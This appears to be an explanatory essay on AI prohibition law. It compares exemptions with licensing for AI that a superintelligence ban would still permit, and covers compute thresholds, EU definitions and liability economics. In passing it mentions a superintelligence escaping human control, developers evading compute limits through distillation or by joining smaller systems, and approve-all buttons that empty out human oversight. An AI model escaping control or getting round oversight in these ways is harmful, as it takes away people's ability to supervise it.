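# Case-by-case licensing and categorical exemptions for AI permitted under a superintelligence ban

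## What a ban on superintelligence would still allow

A prohibition regime for artificial intelligence is a law or treaty that forbids developing some class of AI and states what stays legal. In the proposals of 2025 and 2026, the forbidden class is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Few supporters of such a ban want to give up software that reads medical scans or steers a car, so they need a way to specify which AI stays legal.

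A law banning superintelligence can permit other AI through categorical exemptions, licenses, or both. A categorical exemption describes a class of systems in advance, and anyone may build a system in that class without asking permission. A license is permission that an authority gives for one system or activity after examining it, often with conditions. The choice between them determines, among other things, whether a system that no official has examined is legal.

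### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched it on October 22, 2025. The first signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed it.

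In a one-sentence demand, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". Because the prohibition covers development, a company could not build such a system even for in-house use. The signatories set no end date, and they do not say who would declare the conditions met or how to measure scientific consensus.

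Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, quotes him as calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That reading is partly right, because a prohibition that ends when someone demonstrates safety has the same logic as a license. But here the demonstration concerns superintelligence as a whole, and no single developer can apply for approval.

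The signatories speak warmly but vaguely about the AI that would remain. The Statement opens by saying that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". In Hardin's release, the institute calls for "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in health, energy and education, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore asks for rapid development of tools that help cure diseases. None of this is legal language, and a tool such as a general chatbot may be controllable without being specific to any problem. Being specific also doesn't make a tool acceptable, since a model that designs toxins is specific too.

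The upper boundary is also unsettled. The Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar set a much lower bar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill in the US Congress. Under the bill, a system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system that matched a competent professional in law, medicine and programming, but didn't outperform the best people in any of them, would plausibly fall under the bill and clearly outside the Statement's description. A law with a lower bar covers a larger number of useful systems, which would then need exemptions or licenses.

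### Permitted and forbidden AI share chips and methods

If a legislature tried to avoid the problem by banning the ingredients of superintelligence instead, it would also restrict ordinary AI, which needs the same ingredients. Buntz (2026), in *Eli Lilly’s LillyPod supercomputer goes live with 1,016 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, described a machine that the drug company Eli Lilly runs in Indianapolis for genomics, molecule design and imaging. Its 1,016 processors are of a type that AI companies also buy to train and run chatbots. A few months later, in *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change* (2026), Buntz listed office AI agents among the machine's purposes.

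Chip limits aimed at superintelligence would therefore apply to Lilly too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, present a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Lilly has more than sixty times that many chips, and they are newer and faster than the H100.

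The methods overlap as well. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text. A protein language model learns in much the same way from the amino acid sequences of proteins. One of the largest, ESM3, can propose new proteins. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, the model has 98 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

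That last figure is its training compute: the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that computers performed to train the model. Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For language models a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of pieces of data, called tokens, that the model processes in training. With ESM3's published figures the formula gives a D of about 1.7 trillion. Training compute rises with the size of the model and with the amount of data, and the subject matter does not enter into it. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose Chinese model of 2025, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times the floor that Biohub gives for ESM3. Measured by compute alone, a protein model and a chatbot are neighbors. The draft treaty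 would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a successor to ESM3 could go ahead only if its makers obtained a carve-out.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023, when more than a thousand researchers and executives signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for six months. Far more capable models have since replaced it. An exemption for "models below the frontier" would therefore allow more capable models every year without anyone amending it, while the limit in an exemption for "models no stronger than GPT-4" would stay the same.

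Narrow AI can do one task or a few related tasks. The usual example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, classes it as specialized. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* places ESM3, a protein language model, in the "general-purpose" group with frontier language models, so Epoch AI does not treat every protein model as narrow. Top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialized ones. Driving is an easier case, and Scher and colleagues would expressly allow self-driving cars.

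A narrow AI model is not necessarily safe. Some biological models use a virus's genetic sequence to predict how easily it will spread or whether it will resist drugs. Those predictions could help someone design a vaccine or plan an attack. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, reflected this worry. It required developers of general models to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* recounts.

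Tool AI serves a person's purpose under that person's direction and does not pursue goals on its own. It may be narrow, like a translation program, or fairly general, like a chatbot that writes a letter about almost anything on request and then stops. The term "tool" is hard to use in a legal rule because it describes how a program is set up as much as the program itself. If a developer connects the letter-writing model to a browser and an email account and leaves it to pursue a sales target for a week, few people would still call it a tool, even though its parameters have not changed.

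### One drug-design model under each device

An example illustrates the practical difference between an exemption and a license. Suppose a small company wants to build a model for drug design. A chemist gives it a protein involved in a disease, and the model proposes small molecules that should bind tightly to that protein. To save money, the company starts from an existing language model, which also lets chemists type their requests in plain English. The finished model designs molecules well, but it can also still write computer code and answer questions about tax law, because nobody removed those abilities.

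If a ban exempts "AI systems for the discovery of medicines", a company's lawyer can decide that its model qualifies, and the company can start training the same week. Unless the law also requires registration, officials may never hear of the model. If an authority does hear of it and has doubts, the authority must make the case that the model falls outside the exemption. It might point out that the model also writes code and answers questions about tax law, and the company would reply that all its customers are chemists. To get further, the authority needs usage logs, test results and perhaps the model itself, all of which the company holds. The model stays in use in the meantime, and if the authority is short of staff or has other priorities, it stays in use indefinitely without anyone settling whether it qualifies.

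Now suppose the same ban has no such exemption and requires a license instead. The company still acts first, but now it submits an application describing the model, the training data and the intended customers, along with test results, and waits for a decision. The burden of proof shifts to the company, which must show that the model is safe enough and explain its unrelated abilities. If the evidence is inconclusive, the authority refuses, even though nobody has shown that the model would hurt anyone. The authority can also approve the model with conditions, which is difficult under an exemption. It might require the company to remove the unrelated abilities, or to sell only to registered laboratories. But if the authority never decides, the company can't release the model, and if the model is harmless and works well, patients suffer from the delay.

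Exempt AI is legal until someone successfully challenges it, whereas AI that needs a license is illegal until someone approves it. This difference matters little when the evidence is clear, because a competent authority would stop an obviously dangerous model and allow an obviously safe one under either system. When the evidence is thin, the legal default decides the outcome. Suppose, using made-up thresholds, that an authority can remove a model from the exempt class only by showing that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, while a license applicant must show that the chance of danger is below 1 percent. If the best available tests put that chance at 10 percent, the model would be legal under the exemption and illegal under the licensing rule.

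General-purpose AI probably produces many of these in-between cases. Scher and colleagues argue that limits should be conservative because the field cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. Someone who fears losing useful medicines more than they fear a rogue model could agree that prediction is unreliable and still want AI for drug design to be allowed by default.

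Drafters can make a licensing law more permissive or an exemption stricter. A licensing law may approve applications automatically if the regulator does not object by a deadline. In the US, for example, a drug's sponsor may generally begin the first human trials 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. An exemption may require a company to register its model and, in a dispute, to prove that the model belongs in the exempt class. With enough such requirements, an exemption begins to work like a license. It is therefore worth checking, whichever term a bill uses, who loses when the evidence is inconclusive and what happens if the regulator does not respond.

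When the license applies also matters. If the drug company needs approval only to release its model, it will have already trained the model before a regulator examines it, and its staff may have used it for months. Scher and colleagues hold that this is too late for the most dangerous systems, because once such a system exists, an authority has to police every use of it as well as the training of new ones. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, firms would submit plans to the government before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar added that the bill would not pause all AI and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs, as the signatories of the 2025 Statement had.

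A licensing system can also have no exemptions. In March 2026, Sanders proposed a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders 2026), that would halt this construction until Congress passes a broader AI law. According to the bill's official summary, *Section by Section*, that later law would have to make the government "review and approve AI products before they are released" to ensure they are safe and effective. The summary lists no class of product that could skip the review. Read literally, it would require review of both the drug-design model and an email spam filter.

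### Why the choice is now practical

Several bills before Congress would make some AI depend on official approval. One is the Sanders and Casar ban, which Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) see this as in effect writing into law what the Trump administration already does, which means that some American releases already wait for the government's consent.

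## Rules, standards and the cost of deciding case by case

An authority that approves AI systems one at a time needs expert hours for each one. A legislature that writes a fixed category does most of its thinking once, but the category will misclassify some systems. Economists and philosophers of law have studied this trade-off since the 1970s as a choice between rules and standards, mostly with speed limits and pollution in mind. A rule fixes the content of the law in advance, usually with a number or a list, as in "do not train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP". A standard leaves someone to judge the content in each case, as in "do not train a model that is unreasonably dangerous".

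### Counting the cost

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated the precision of a law as something a legislature has to spend resources on. A speed limit takes some study to set, but afterwards drivers can read it off a sign and police can check compliance with a radar gun. A law against driving "unreasonably fast" takes almost no work to write, but drivers, police and courts have to work out what it means in each case. A precise law also prohibits some harmless conduct, misses some harmful conduct and needs amending when conditions change.

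Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by timing. Under a rule, officials work out what is acceptable before people act, while under a standard an adjudicator does so afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create and standards take more work to interpret and apply, so the choice between them depends largely on how often the same kind of case comes up. Settling it in advance saves a great deal of repeated work if it comes up thousands of times, but the advance study could be wasted if it may never come up.

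Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 for each case in which somebody applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per case. For n cases the totals are

rule: 100 + n

standard: 10 + 5n

The standard starts out 90 cheaper than the rule, but each case reduces that difference by 4, so the totals are equal at 90 ÷ 4 = 22.5 cases. After 22 cases, the standard has cost 120 and the rule 122. After 23, the standard has cost 125 and the rule 123, and the rule's advantage grows with every further case.

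That calculation assumes that the rule stays good once someone has written it. Suppose instead that AI changes so fast that the rule needs rewriting every year at the full price of 100, while the words "reasonably safe" can stand. Earlier years' cases no longer help to pay for the rule. It has to earn back its cost within twelve months, which takes about 25 cases a year, every year. Over ten years the totals look like this:

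| Cases per year | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every year | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 510 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,300 | 1,510 |
| 1,000 | 10,100 | 11,000 | 50,010 |

Having to rewrite a rule every year makes individual judgment the better choice at 10 cases a year, but makes little difference at 1,000. On these figures, the speed of AI progress is a reason to prefer individual judgment over fixed rules only where cases are few, though people often cite it without that limit. The threshold depends on how quickly the rule goes out of date. If a rule lasted four months instead of a year, there would have to be about 75 cases a year to make it worthwhile.

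A standard can also become cheaper to apply as cases accumulate, because each decision guides later ones. If precedents cut the cost of a case from 5 to 2, the rule in the first example would not become cheaper than the standard until the 91st case. But precedents about last year's models go out of date too, so an authority in a fast-moving field can't count on much of that saving.

Developers bear part of the cost of each case, which affects how they behave. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A two-person company can check in an afternoon whether its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. To find out whether its model is "reasonably safe", it would need a lawyer and probably a testing laboratory, so it may guess instead.

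### Counting the mistakes

The totals so far leave out the harm from deciding a case wrongly. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalization, meaning one that officials keep applying even when it defeats its own purpose. Judith Wagner DeCew's review of the book recounts his example of a ban on drinking under the age of 21. The rule is under-inclusive because it allows people over 21 to drink even if they can't do so responsibly. It is also over-inclusive because it stops 20-year-olds who would drink sensibly. Schauer does not regard such a rule as defective. The misfits give lawmakers a reason to consider revising it, but if officials set it aside whenever it misfired, they would be deciding by its purpose alone and would no longer have a rule.

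A compute limit blocks some harmless models and allows some dangerous ones. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop even a harmless successor to ESM3, but not a much smaller model that predicts how easily a virus spreads.

Kaplow warns against blaming crude results on the use of rules. A legislature can write a detailed rule, with separate limits for protein models and chatbots, and a court can apply a standard crudely by looking at only one or two facts. How well the law fits depends on how many relevant facts go into the decision, which is separate from whether officials work those facts out early or late. The distinction is sound, but it helps less with AI than with speeding because nobody can yet list in advance all the facts that make a model dangerous.

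The cost of mistakes can outweigh every other cost. Suppose the rule misclassifies 10 percent of systems, individual review misclassifies 4 percent, and each mistake costs h on average. A case then costs 1 + 0.10h under the rule and 5 + 0.04h under the standard. If h is 10, a case costs 2 under the rule and 5.4 under the standard, so the rule is still cheaper overall once there are enough cases. If h is above about 67, the standard is cheaper per case as well as cheaper to write, so it is cheaper overall for any number of cases. If h is 1,000, a case costs 101 under the rule and 45 under the standard.

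The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Problems With Rules* (1995), pays more attention to the people who apply the law. A rule makes it harder for officials to favor their friends, and it can embolden them when they face an angry applicant, because they can point to the text. Rules also encourage evasion. A developer could stay under a compute limit by training several smaller systems and connecting them afterwards, which complies with the limit's wording but defeats its purpose. And when officials find a rule too harsh to enforce, they may quietly stop enforcing it, which gives them discretion that outsiders cannot see or challenge.

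### Who acts first and how the test is worded

Whether a developer needs permission to go ahead is a separate question from whether the test is a number or a judgment. Lawmakers elsewhere have used all four combinations. Debates about AI often conflate the two questions. People who want "clear rules" tend to ask for exemptions, and people who want "flexible oversight" tend to ask for licenses.

| | Test worded as a rule | Test worded as a standard |
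|---|---|---|
| Exemption (act without asking) | Ultralight aircraft in the US, which must stay under fixed limits on weight, fuel and speed. For AI: any model below a set training compute | Food ingredients in the US that qualified experts generally recognize as safe. For AI: any "controllable tool" |
| License (ask first) | Generic drugs, whose absorption must match the original's within fixed limits. For AI: any model that scores below a set limit on named danger tests | New drugs, whose benefits must outweigh their risks in the regulator's judgment. For AI: any model the authority finds reasonably safe |

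A single-seat powered ultralight needs no airworthiness certificate if it weighs less than 254 pounds empty, carries no more than five gallons of fuel and cannot exceed 55 knots in level flight. Its builder can check these limits with a scale and a few measurements. The test for a food ingredient has no numerical threshold and depends on whether experts generally consider the ingredient safe. The food company may decide for itself whether its ingredient meets that test.

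The US Food and Drug Administration reviews both generic and new drugs before they are sold. The maker of a generic has to show, among other things, that the body absorbs it much as it absorbs the original, and the agency's usual statistical limits for that comparison are 80 and 125 percent. For a new drug, officials have no numerical limit for deciding whether fewer heart attacks justify more liver damage, so they weigh the evidence. An authority can therefore examine every product in advance and still use a fixed numerical test for some of them.

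Vague wording is riskier in an exemption than in a license because developers interpret an exemption themselves. If an exemption covers "controllable tools", each developer can act on its own reading of the term until somebody challenges it, so those who read it most broadly gain the most. When a license requires a model to be "controllable", the licensing authority decides what that means unless a court overturns its reading.

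### Control before harm and liability after it

If an AI system exempt from licensing injures someone, the victim may be able to sue the developer for compensation, and that prospect gives the developer a reason to take care. A lawmaker who exempts a class of AI therefore relies largely on liability after harm occurs, whereas licensing imposes control beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell compares the two methods in general terms in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He identifies four considerations: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each method costs to run.

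The attraction of liability is that a company can arrive at the right amount of care without any official having to know what that amount is. In Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) the argument runs as follows. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society is best off with the x that minimizes

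x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the company pays h whenever it causes an accident. It then faces the same sum and chooses the same x, and a court needs only to observe the harm. Under the negligence rule the company pays only if it took too little care, so the court must also work out how much care was enough.

Liability gives a company too little incentive to take precautions when the harm it could cause exceeds what it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company whose assets A are less than the harm h in effect minimizes x + p(x)A, where x is its spending on precautions and p(x) is the probability of harm. For example, suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a model that could do $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution costing $50 million would cut the probability of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution would lower expected damage by $5 billion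 but the developer's own expected payment by only $5 million, so a developer that considered only money would not buy it.

Raising the damages doesn't help, because a company that can't pay for the harm it caused can't pay a larger sum either. Shavell recommends higher damages where injurers often escape suit. If the harm is h and victims succeed in holding the injurer liable with probability q, a payment of h/q restores the incentive.

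Liability saves on administration because courts act only when something has gone wrong. If one exempt tool in a thousand injures somebody, a court may examine only that tool, whereas a licensing authority would have examined all thousand. But lawsuits are expensive. According to Shavell, several estimates put their administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Liability alone is well suited to harms like a spam filter deleting a contract, because the customer knows what happened and whom to blame, and the vendor can probably pay. It would work poorly for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, since the damage could exceed any company's assets and investigators might never connect the outbreak to the model. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no functioning court to hear a claim. Developers usually know more about their models than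 officials do, which counts in favor of liability in Shavell's framework, but they have little reason to spend on safety if most of the loss would fall on others.

The negligence rule also leads companies to engage in risky activities too often, because a company that takes due care pays nothing for the risk that remains. Shavell notes that this excess matters more when the expected harm is larger. A careful laboratory would have no financial reason to consider the remaining risk when deciding whether to train another frontier model. A licensing authority can limit the number of training runs as well as require care in each.

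Lawmakers can combine regulation with liability. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), regulators know too little about the risk, and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, so using both methods is generally better than using either alone. For AI, this suggests that a license should not protect its holder from lawsuits. It also suggests making some exemptions conditional on the developer's ability to pay, since Shavell lists minimum asset requirements among the responses to injurers' inability to pay (the judgment-proof problem).

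### Which AI suits which treatment

These arguments favor fixed categories for systems that are numerous, similar and low in risk. Many companies sell translation programs and spam filters, so an official would learn little from examining the thousandth. A wrong decision would do limited damage, and a customer could sue. By contrast, only a handful of companies make frontier models, each model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, and a mistake could cause more damage than the developer could ever pay for. The main reason to review these models individually is the damage a wrong decision could do. Administrative costs would not decide between the two approaches, because if each company released several models a year, the caseload might come close to the 25 a year at which the rewritten rule broke even.

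Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this theory to frontier AI. They use the term "principles" instead of the more usual "standards", and they treat the choice between principles and rules as a spectrum. After examining nine safety practices, from dangerous-capability tests to security, they recommend that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risk to "an acceptable level". Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor developers' compliance, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would meanwhile build their own expertise, and the law would include more rules as good practice became clear. Rules could set some duties from the start, such as which categories of information developers must report.

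Their case depends on several explicit assumptions. They think that safety methods are too immature for anyone to prescribe, that frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones, that an official can judge a safety plan more easily than write a detailed rule, and that frontier developers are rich enough to live with legal uncertainty. The last assumption would not hold for the small drug-design company in the earlier example, which might abandon its model if it could not tell whether the model was legal. But Schuett and colleagues would apply their close oversight only to frontier developers, and want lighter oversight for the vast majority of AI systems.

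Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures already existed, if academics or others could improve them about as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a main aim. American nuclear regulation largely began with concrete rules that in-house experts wrote, and later moved toward principles. For AI, Schuett and colleagues propose starting with principles and moving toward detailed rules later.

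Even a law based on a broad principle has to define whom it covers, because, as Schuett and colleagues point out, developers must be able to tell whether a requirement applies before they have to comply with it. A law cannot sensibly require a license to train "models with dangerous capabilities", because such capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and the developer would not know beforehand whether it needed a license. Training compute is easier to estimate in advance. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to pick out general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. But compute is only a rough sign of capability, which is itself only a rough sign of risk, so Schuett and colleagues treat such thresholds as a first filter. Licensing of training would therefore combine a rule for who must apply with a standard for who gets a license.

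Schuett and colleagues recommend how to word the test, though they were not designing a prohibition. They leave open who acts first and whether enforcement should be through licenses, fines or liability.

### Discretion under pressure

Officials would be using their judgment on the models they face the most pressure to approve. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a finished model wants permission to sell it, and a government that fears a foreign rival may want the same. The few companies that apply will deal with the same officials year after year, and Schuett and colleagues warn that regulators may be captured, meaning they come to serve the industry they oversee. As Sunstein observed, an official with a fixed number can refuse and point to it. If the rule says only "acceptable risk", the official has to defend a personal judgment against the company's experts.

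Pressure on reviewers could reverse the result of the earlier example. When mistakes cost 1,000 each, individual review beats the rule as long as reviewers err in fewer than 9.6 percent of cases. The example puts their error rate at 4 percent. If pressure tripled it to 12 percent, a case would cost 125 under review and 101 under the rule, making the crude rule the better choice. The argument for reviewing dangerous AI individually therefore depends on having reviewers who can resist pressure.

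An overall error rate also combines two kinds of mistake, licensing a dangerous system (a false approval) and refusing a safe one (a false refusal). Pressure from applicants mainly produces false approvals, while a strict limit mainly produces false refusals. If a false approval could be catastrophic and a false refusal delays a useful product, a strict rule can be safer even when it gets more cases wrong.

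Companies also lobby over rules, but much of that lobbying takes place before a particular finished model is waiting for release. It is also easier to see its results. Anyone can see when a limit moves from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while outsiders may never notice when an official accepts a weaker safety argument than last year's. Fast technical progress reduces this advantage because rules must be rewritten more often, which makes them more expensive and gives developers more chances to ask for a higher limit.

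Schuett and colleagues leave open whether companies that put profit before safety would more readily exploit a broad principle, by reading it in their own favor, or a detailed rule, by satisfying it on paper while missing its point. A partial answer is to let officials refuse a model that passes every numerical test, but not approve one that fails any of them. Officials could still act on dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the tests, and a developer would gain nothing by pressing them to overlook a failed test. The drawback is that some safe models would stay off the market while an outdated test remained in force, and their developers would have to persuade the legislature to change it.

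## Writing a legal definition of exempt narrow or tool AI

A statute that exempts some AI from a superintelligence ban needs a definition that also works for products nobody has built yet, and developers who want to avoid licensing will look for ways to fit that definition. Drafters can define exempt AI by a list of uses, the developer's declared purpose, the range of tasks a system can do, how independently it acts, how well it performs, or its training compute. Most actual texts combine two or three of these criteria.

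### Listed uses and declared purposes

The European Union has gone furthest in separating general from specialized AI in legal language, although its AI Act bans neither. The Act places documentation and copyright duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which models count as general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

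The officials list specialized models that would normally fall outside the category even at 10²⁴ FLOP, including models for transcribing speech, reading text aloud, sharpening images, filling in missing parts of images, playing chess or video games, modeling "weather patterns or physical systems", composing songs, and making sound effects. A developer can check such a list in minutes. But protein models are not on it, so their makers would have to argue that a protein is a physical system. A nuclear warhead is also a physical system, so a program for simulating warheads would fit the same words. Under the AI Act, a specialized model is excused only from some paperwork, so the loose wording matters little. Under a ban, it would let a company build the warhead program without a license.

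An exemption can instead depend on a system's purpose. The AI Act elsewhere defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a ban exempted systems "intended for the discovery of medicines", a company could make a general language model fit the exemption by rewriting these documents. The wording would still hold companies to the purpose they declare, so the drug-design company in the earlier example would lose its exemption if it began selling its model to tax lawyers. It would not stop a customer from using the system for another purpose, or restrict a developer that never sells its system.

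The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. That exclusion makes sense in a law about products, but if a legislature copied the definition into a ban on superintelligence, even the most dangerous system a company could build would be exempt while it stayed in the laboratory.

### Range of tasks and compute in the European guidelines

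Under the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission concedes that this gives developers no specific criteria to check. Counting tasks would not help much, because the count depends on how someone describes the work, and a developer who wants the exemption will choose the description that makes the product sound narrowest. A program that translates among 100 languages performs either one task (translation) or 9,900 (each language into each of the others). A coding agent, which writes and runs software to reach a user's goal, can also be described as performing one task, even though software can do things as different as filing taxes and steering a telescope.

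To give companies something they can calculate, the Commission added a test of compute and output. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Officials chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they think no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The compute figure is typical for a model with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, but a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters stays under the threshold at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer used about eleven times as much data.

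An earlier draft set the figure at 10²² FLOP, according to a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples were unrepresentative because they came from academic groups and nonprofits doing research.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the test is "not an absolute rule". A model above the compute threshold is not covered if it lacks significant generality, and a model below the threshold is covered if it has significant generality. The threshold therefore gives a quick first answer, but disputed cases are decided by the vague standard of generality. This works well for a speech transcriber that needed a lot of compute. Under a ban, however, a small developer could not fully rely on staying below the threshold, and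 a large one could always argue that its model lacked significant generality.

The output test also has a gap. ESM3, the protein model with more than ten times the threshold compute, would probably fall outside the category because it produces proteins instead of sentences, regardless of what those proteins do. The drug-design company might try to use the same gap by removing the chat window and showing customers only molecules. The phrase "can generate" arguably prevents this, since the underlying model can still write code and answer tax questions, but a definition based on what a product displays would not.

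A compute limit also encourages distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model. A company could train a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then use its answers to train a small one with 8 × 10²² FLOP. The small model would fall below the limit even if it had much of the large one's ability. Estimates may also be off by 30 percent, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²² FLOP could have used up to 1.04 × 10²³.

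### Autonomy and Aguirre's three-part test

The European test does not depend on whether a system acts on its own, a central concern for people who want AI to remain a tool. In the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines tool AI as AI that avoids this combination and stays under meaningful human control. He would regulate systems with only one or two of the properties more lightly.

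Aguirre defines a system as having strong autonomy if it can perform long, many-step tasks or consequential actions in the world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, does things nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new tasks. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow, and Aguirre rates GPT-4 as general but not autonomous or expert-level.

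If a legislature turned this into an exemption, a system would be exempt whenever it was weak in any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence. A developer could weaken whichever was capable of being weakened most cheaply. That will often be autonomy, which depends heavily on how someone sets the system up. A company could make its agent stop every hour for a human's approval, then give the customer a button that approves everything in advance. It is unclear whether this would still count as "significant" oversight. Drafters could do better by stating what the person has to do, such as approving each payment, message or change made to another computer before it takes effect. Even then, the exemption would cover a passive system that gives someone an excellent plan for an attack to carry out themselves.

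### Matching or exceeding human performance

A definition by capability compares a system with people. Sanders and Casar give the most disputable example in a summary that defines superintelligence as AI able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches people is not superintelligent in any ordinary sense, so the ban may cover much more than its title suggests.

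How much more the bill would forbid depends on which people its drafters mean by "human." In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre points out that there is no single human level, because people differ enormously and AI is far above them at some tasks and below them at others. He instead sorts AI into several levels. General systems that perform as well as an average person are "human-competitive," and he puts OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both on sale in 2024, at this level. The next level is expert performance across most tasks. The top level is superintelligence, which would outperform the combined expertise of humanity, and Aguirre knows of no example. If "human" in the bill means an average person, the bill would permanently forbid chatbots that were two years old when its sponsors announced it.

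The sponsors presumably did not intend that. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the targets as "machines humans cannot control". The bill would also pause advanced AI until a regulator has written safety rules. If the permanent ban already covered everything at average human level, the pause would have almost nothing left to apply to, and American courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. A judge would therefore have a reason to read "match" narrowly, but a developer facing up to 20 years in prison might not want to rely on that.

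The wording may also have changed. The two lawmakers unveiled the bill on September 23, 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also wrote "exceeds". Journalists paraphrase, so this does not prove that the sponsors dropped "match". The choice between "match" and "exceed" probably decides whether the ban covers systems that only equal competent professionals.

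Someone who fears losing control of AI could defend the lower bar. A prohibition that starts only when a system beats everyone at everything may start too late, and developers cannot train a system to a precise level just below the bar. This is a good argument for requiring permission at human level, but a weaker one for permanently banning everything above it. The 2025 Statement sets a much higher bar, which a company could evade by building a superhuman AI researcher that is poor at law, medicine and poetry.

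A definition that lists dangerous abilities doesn't need to compare AI with people. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. These tests apply even to narrow systems. That seems right for a model that designs toxins, but it seems absurd for the deception test to cover a poker program because it bluffs.

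Drafters who want to replace all of this with test scores may find that the tests are not yet reliable enough. Mason Hayes & Curran reported that while the European guidelines were still in draft, the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these parts of the Act, considered capability tests "too immature" to classify models reliably. In the final version, the Commission left open whether to use them later.

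### Four systems under three definitions

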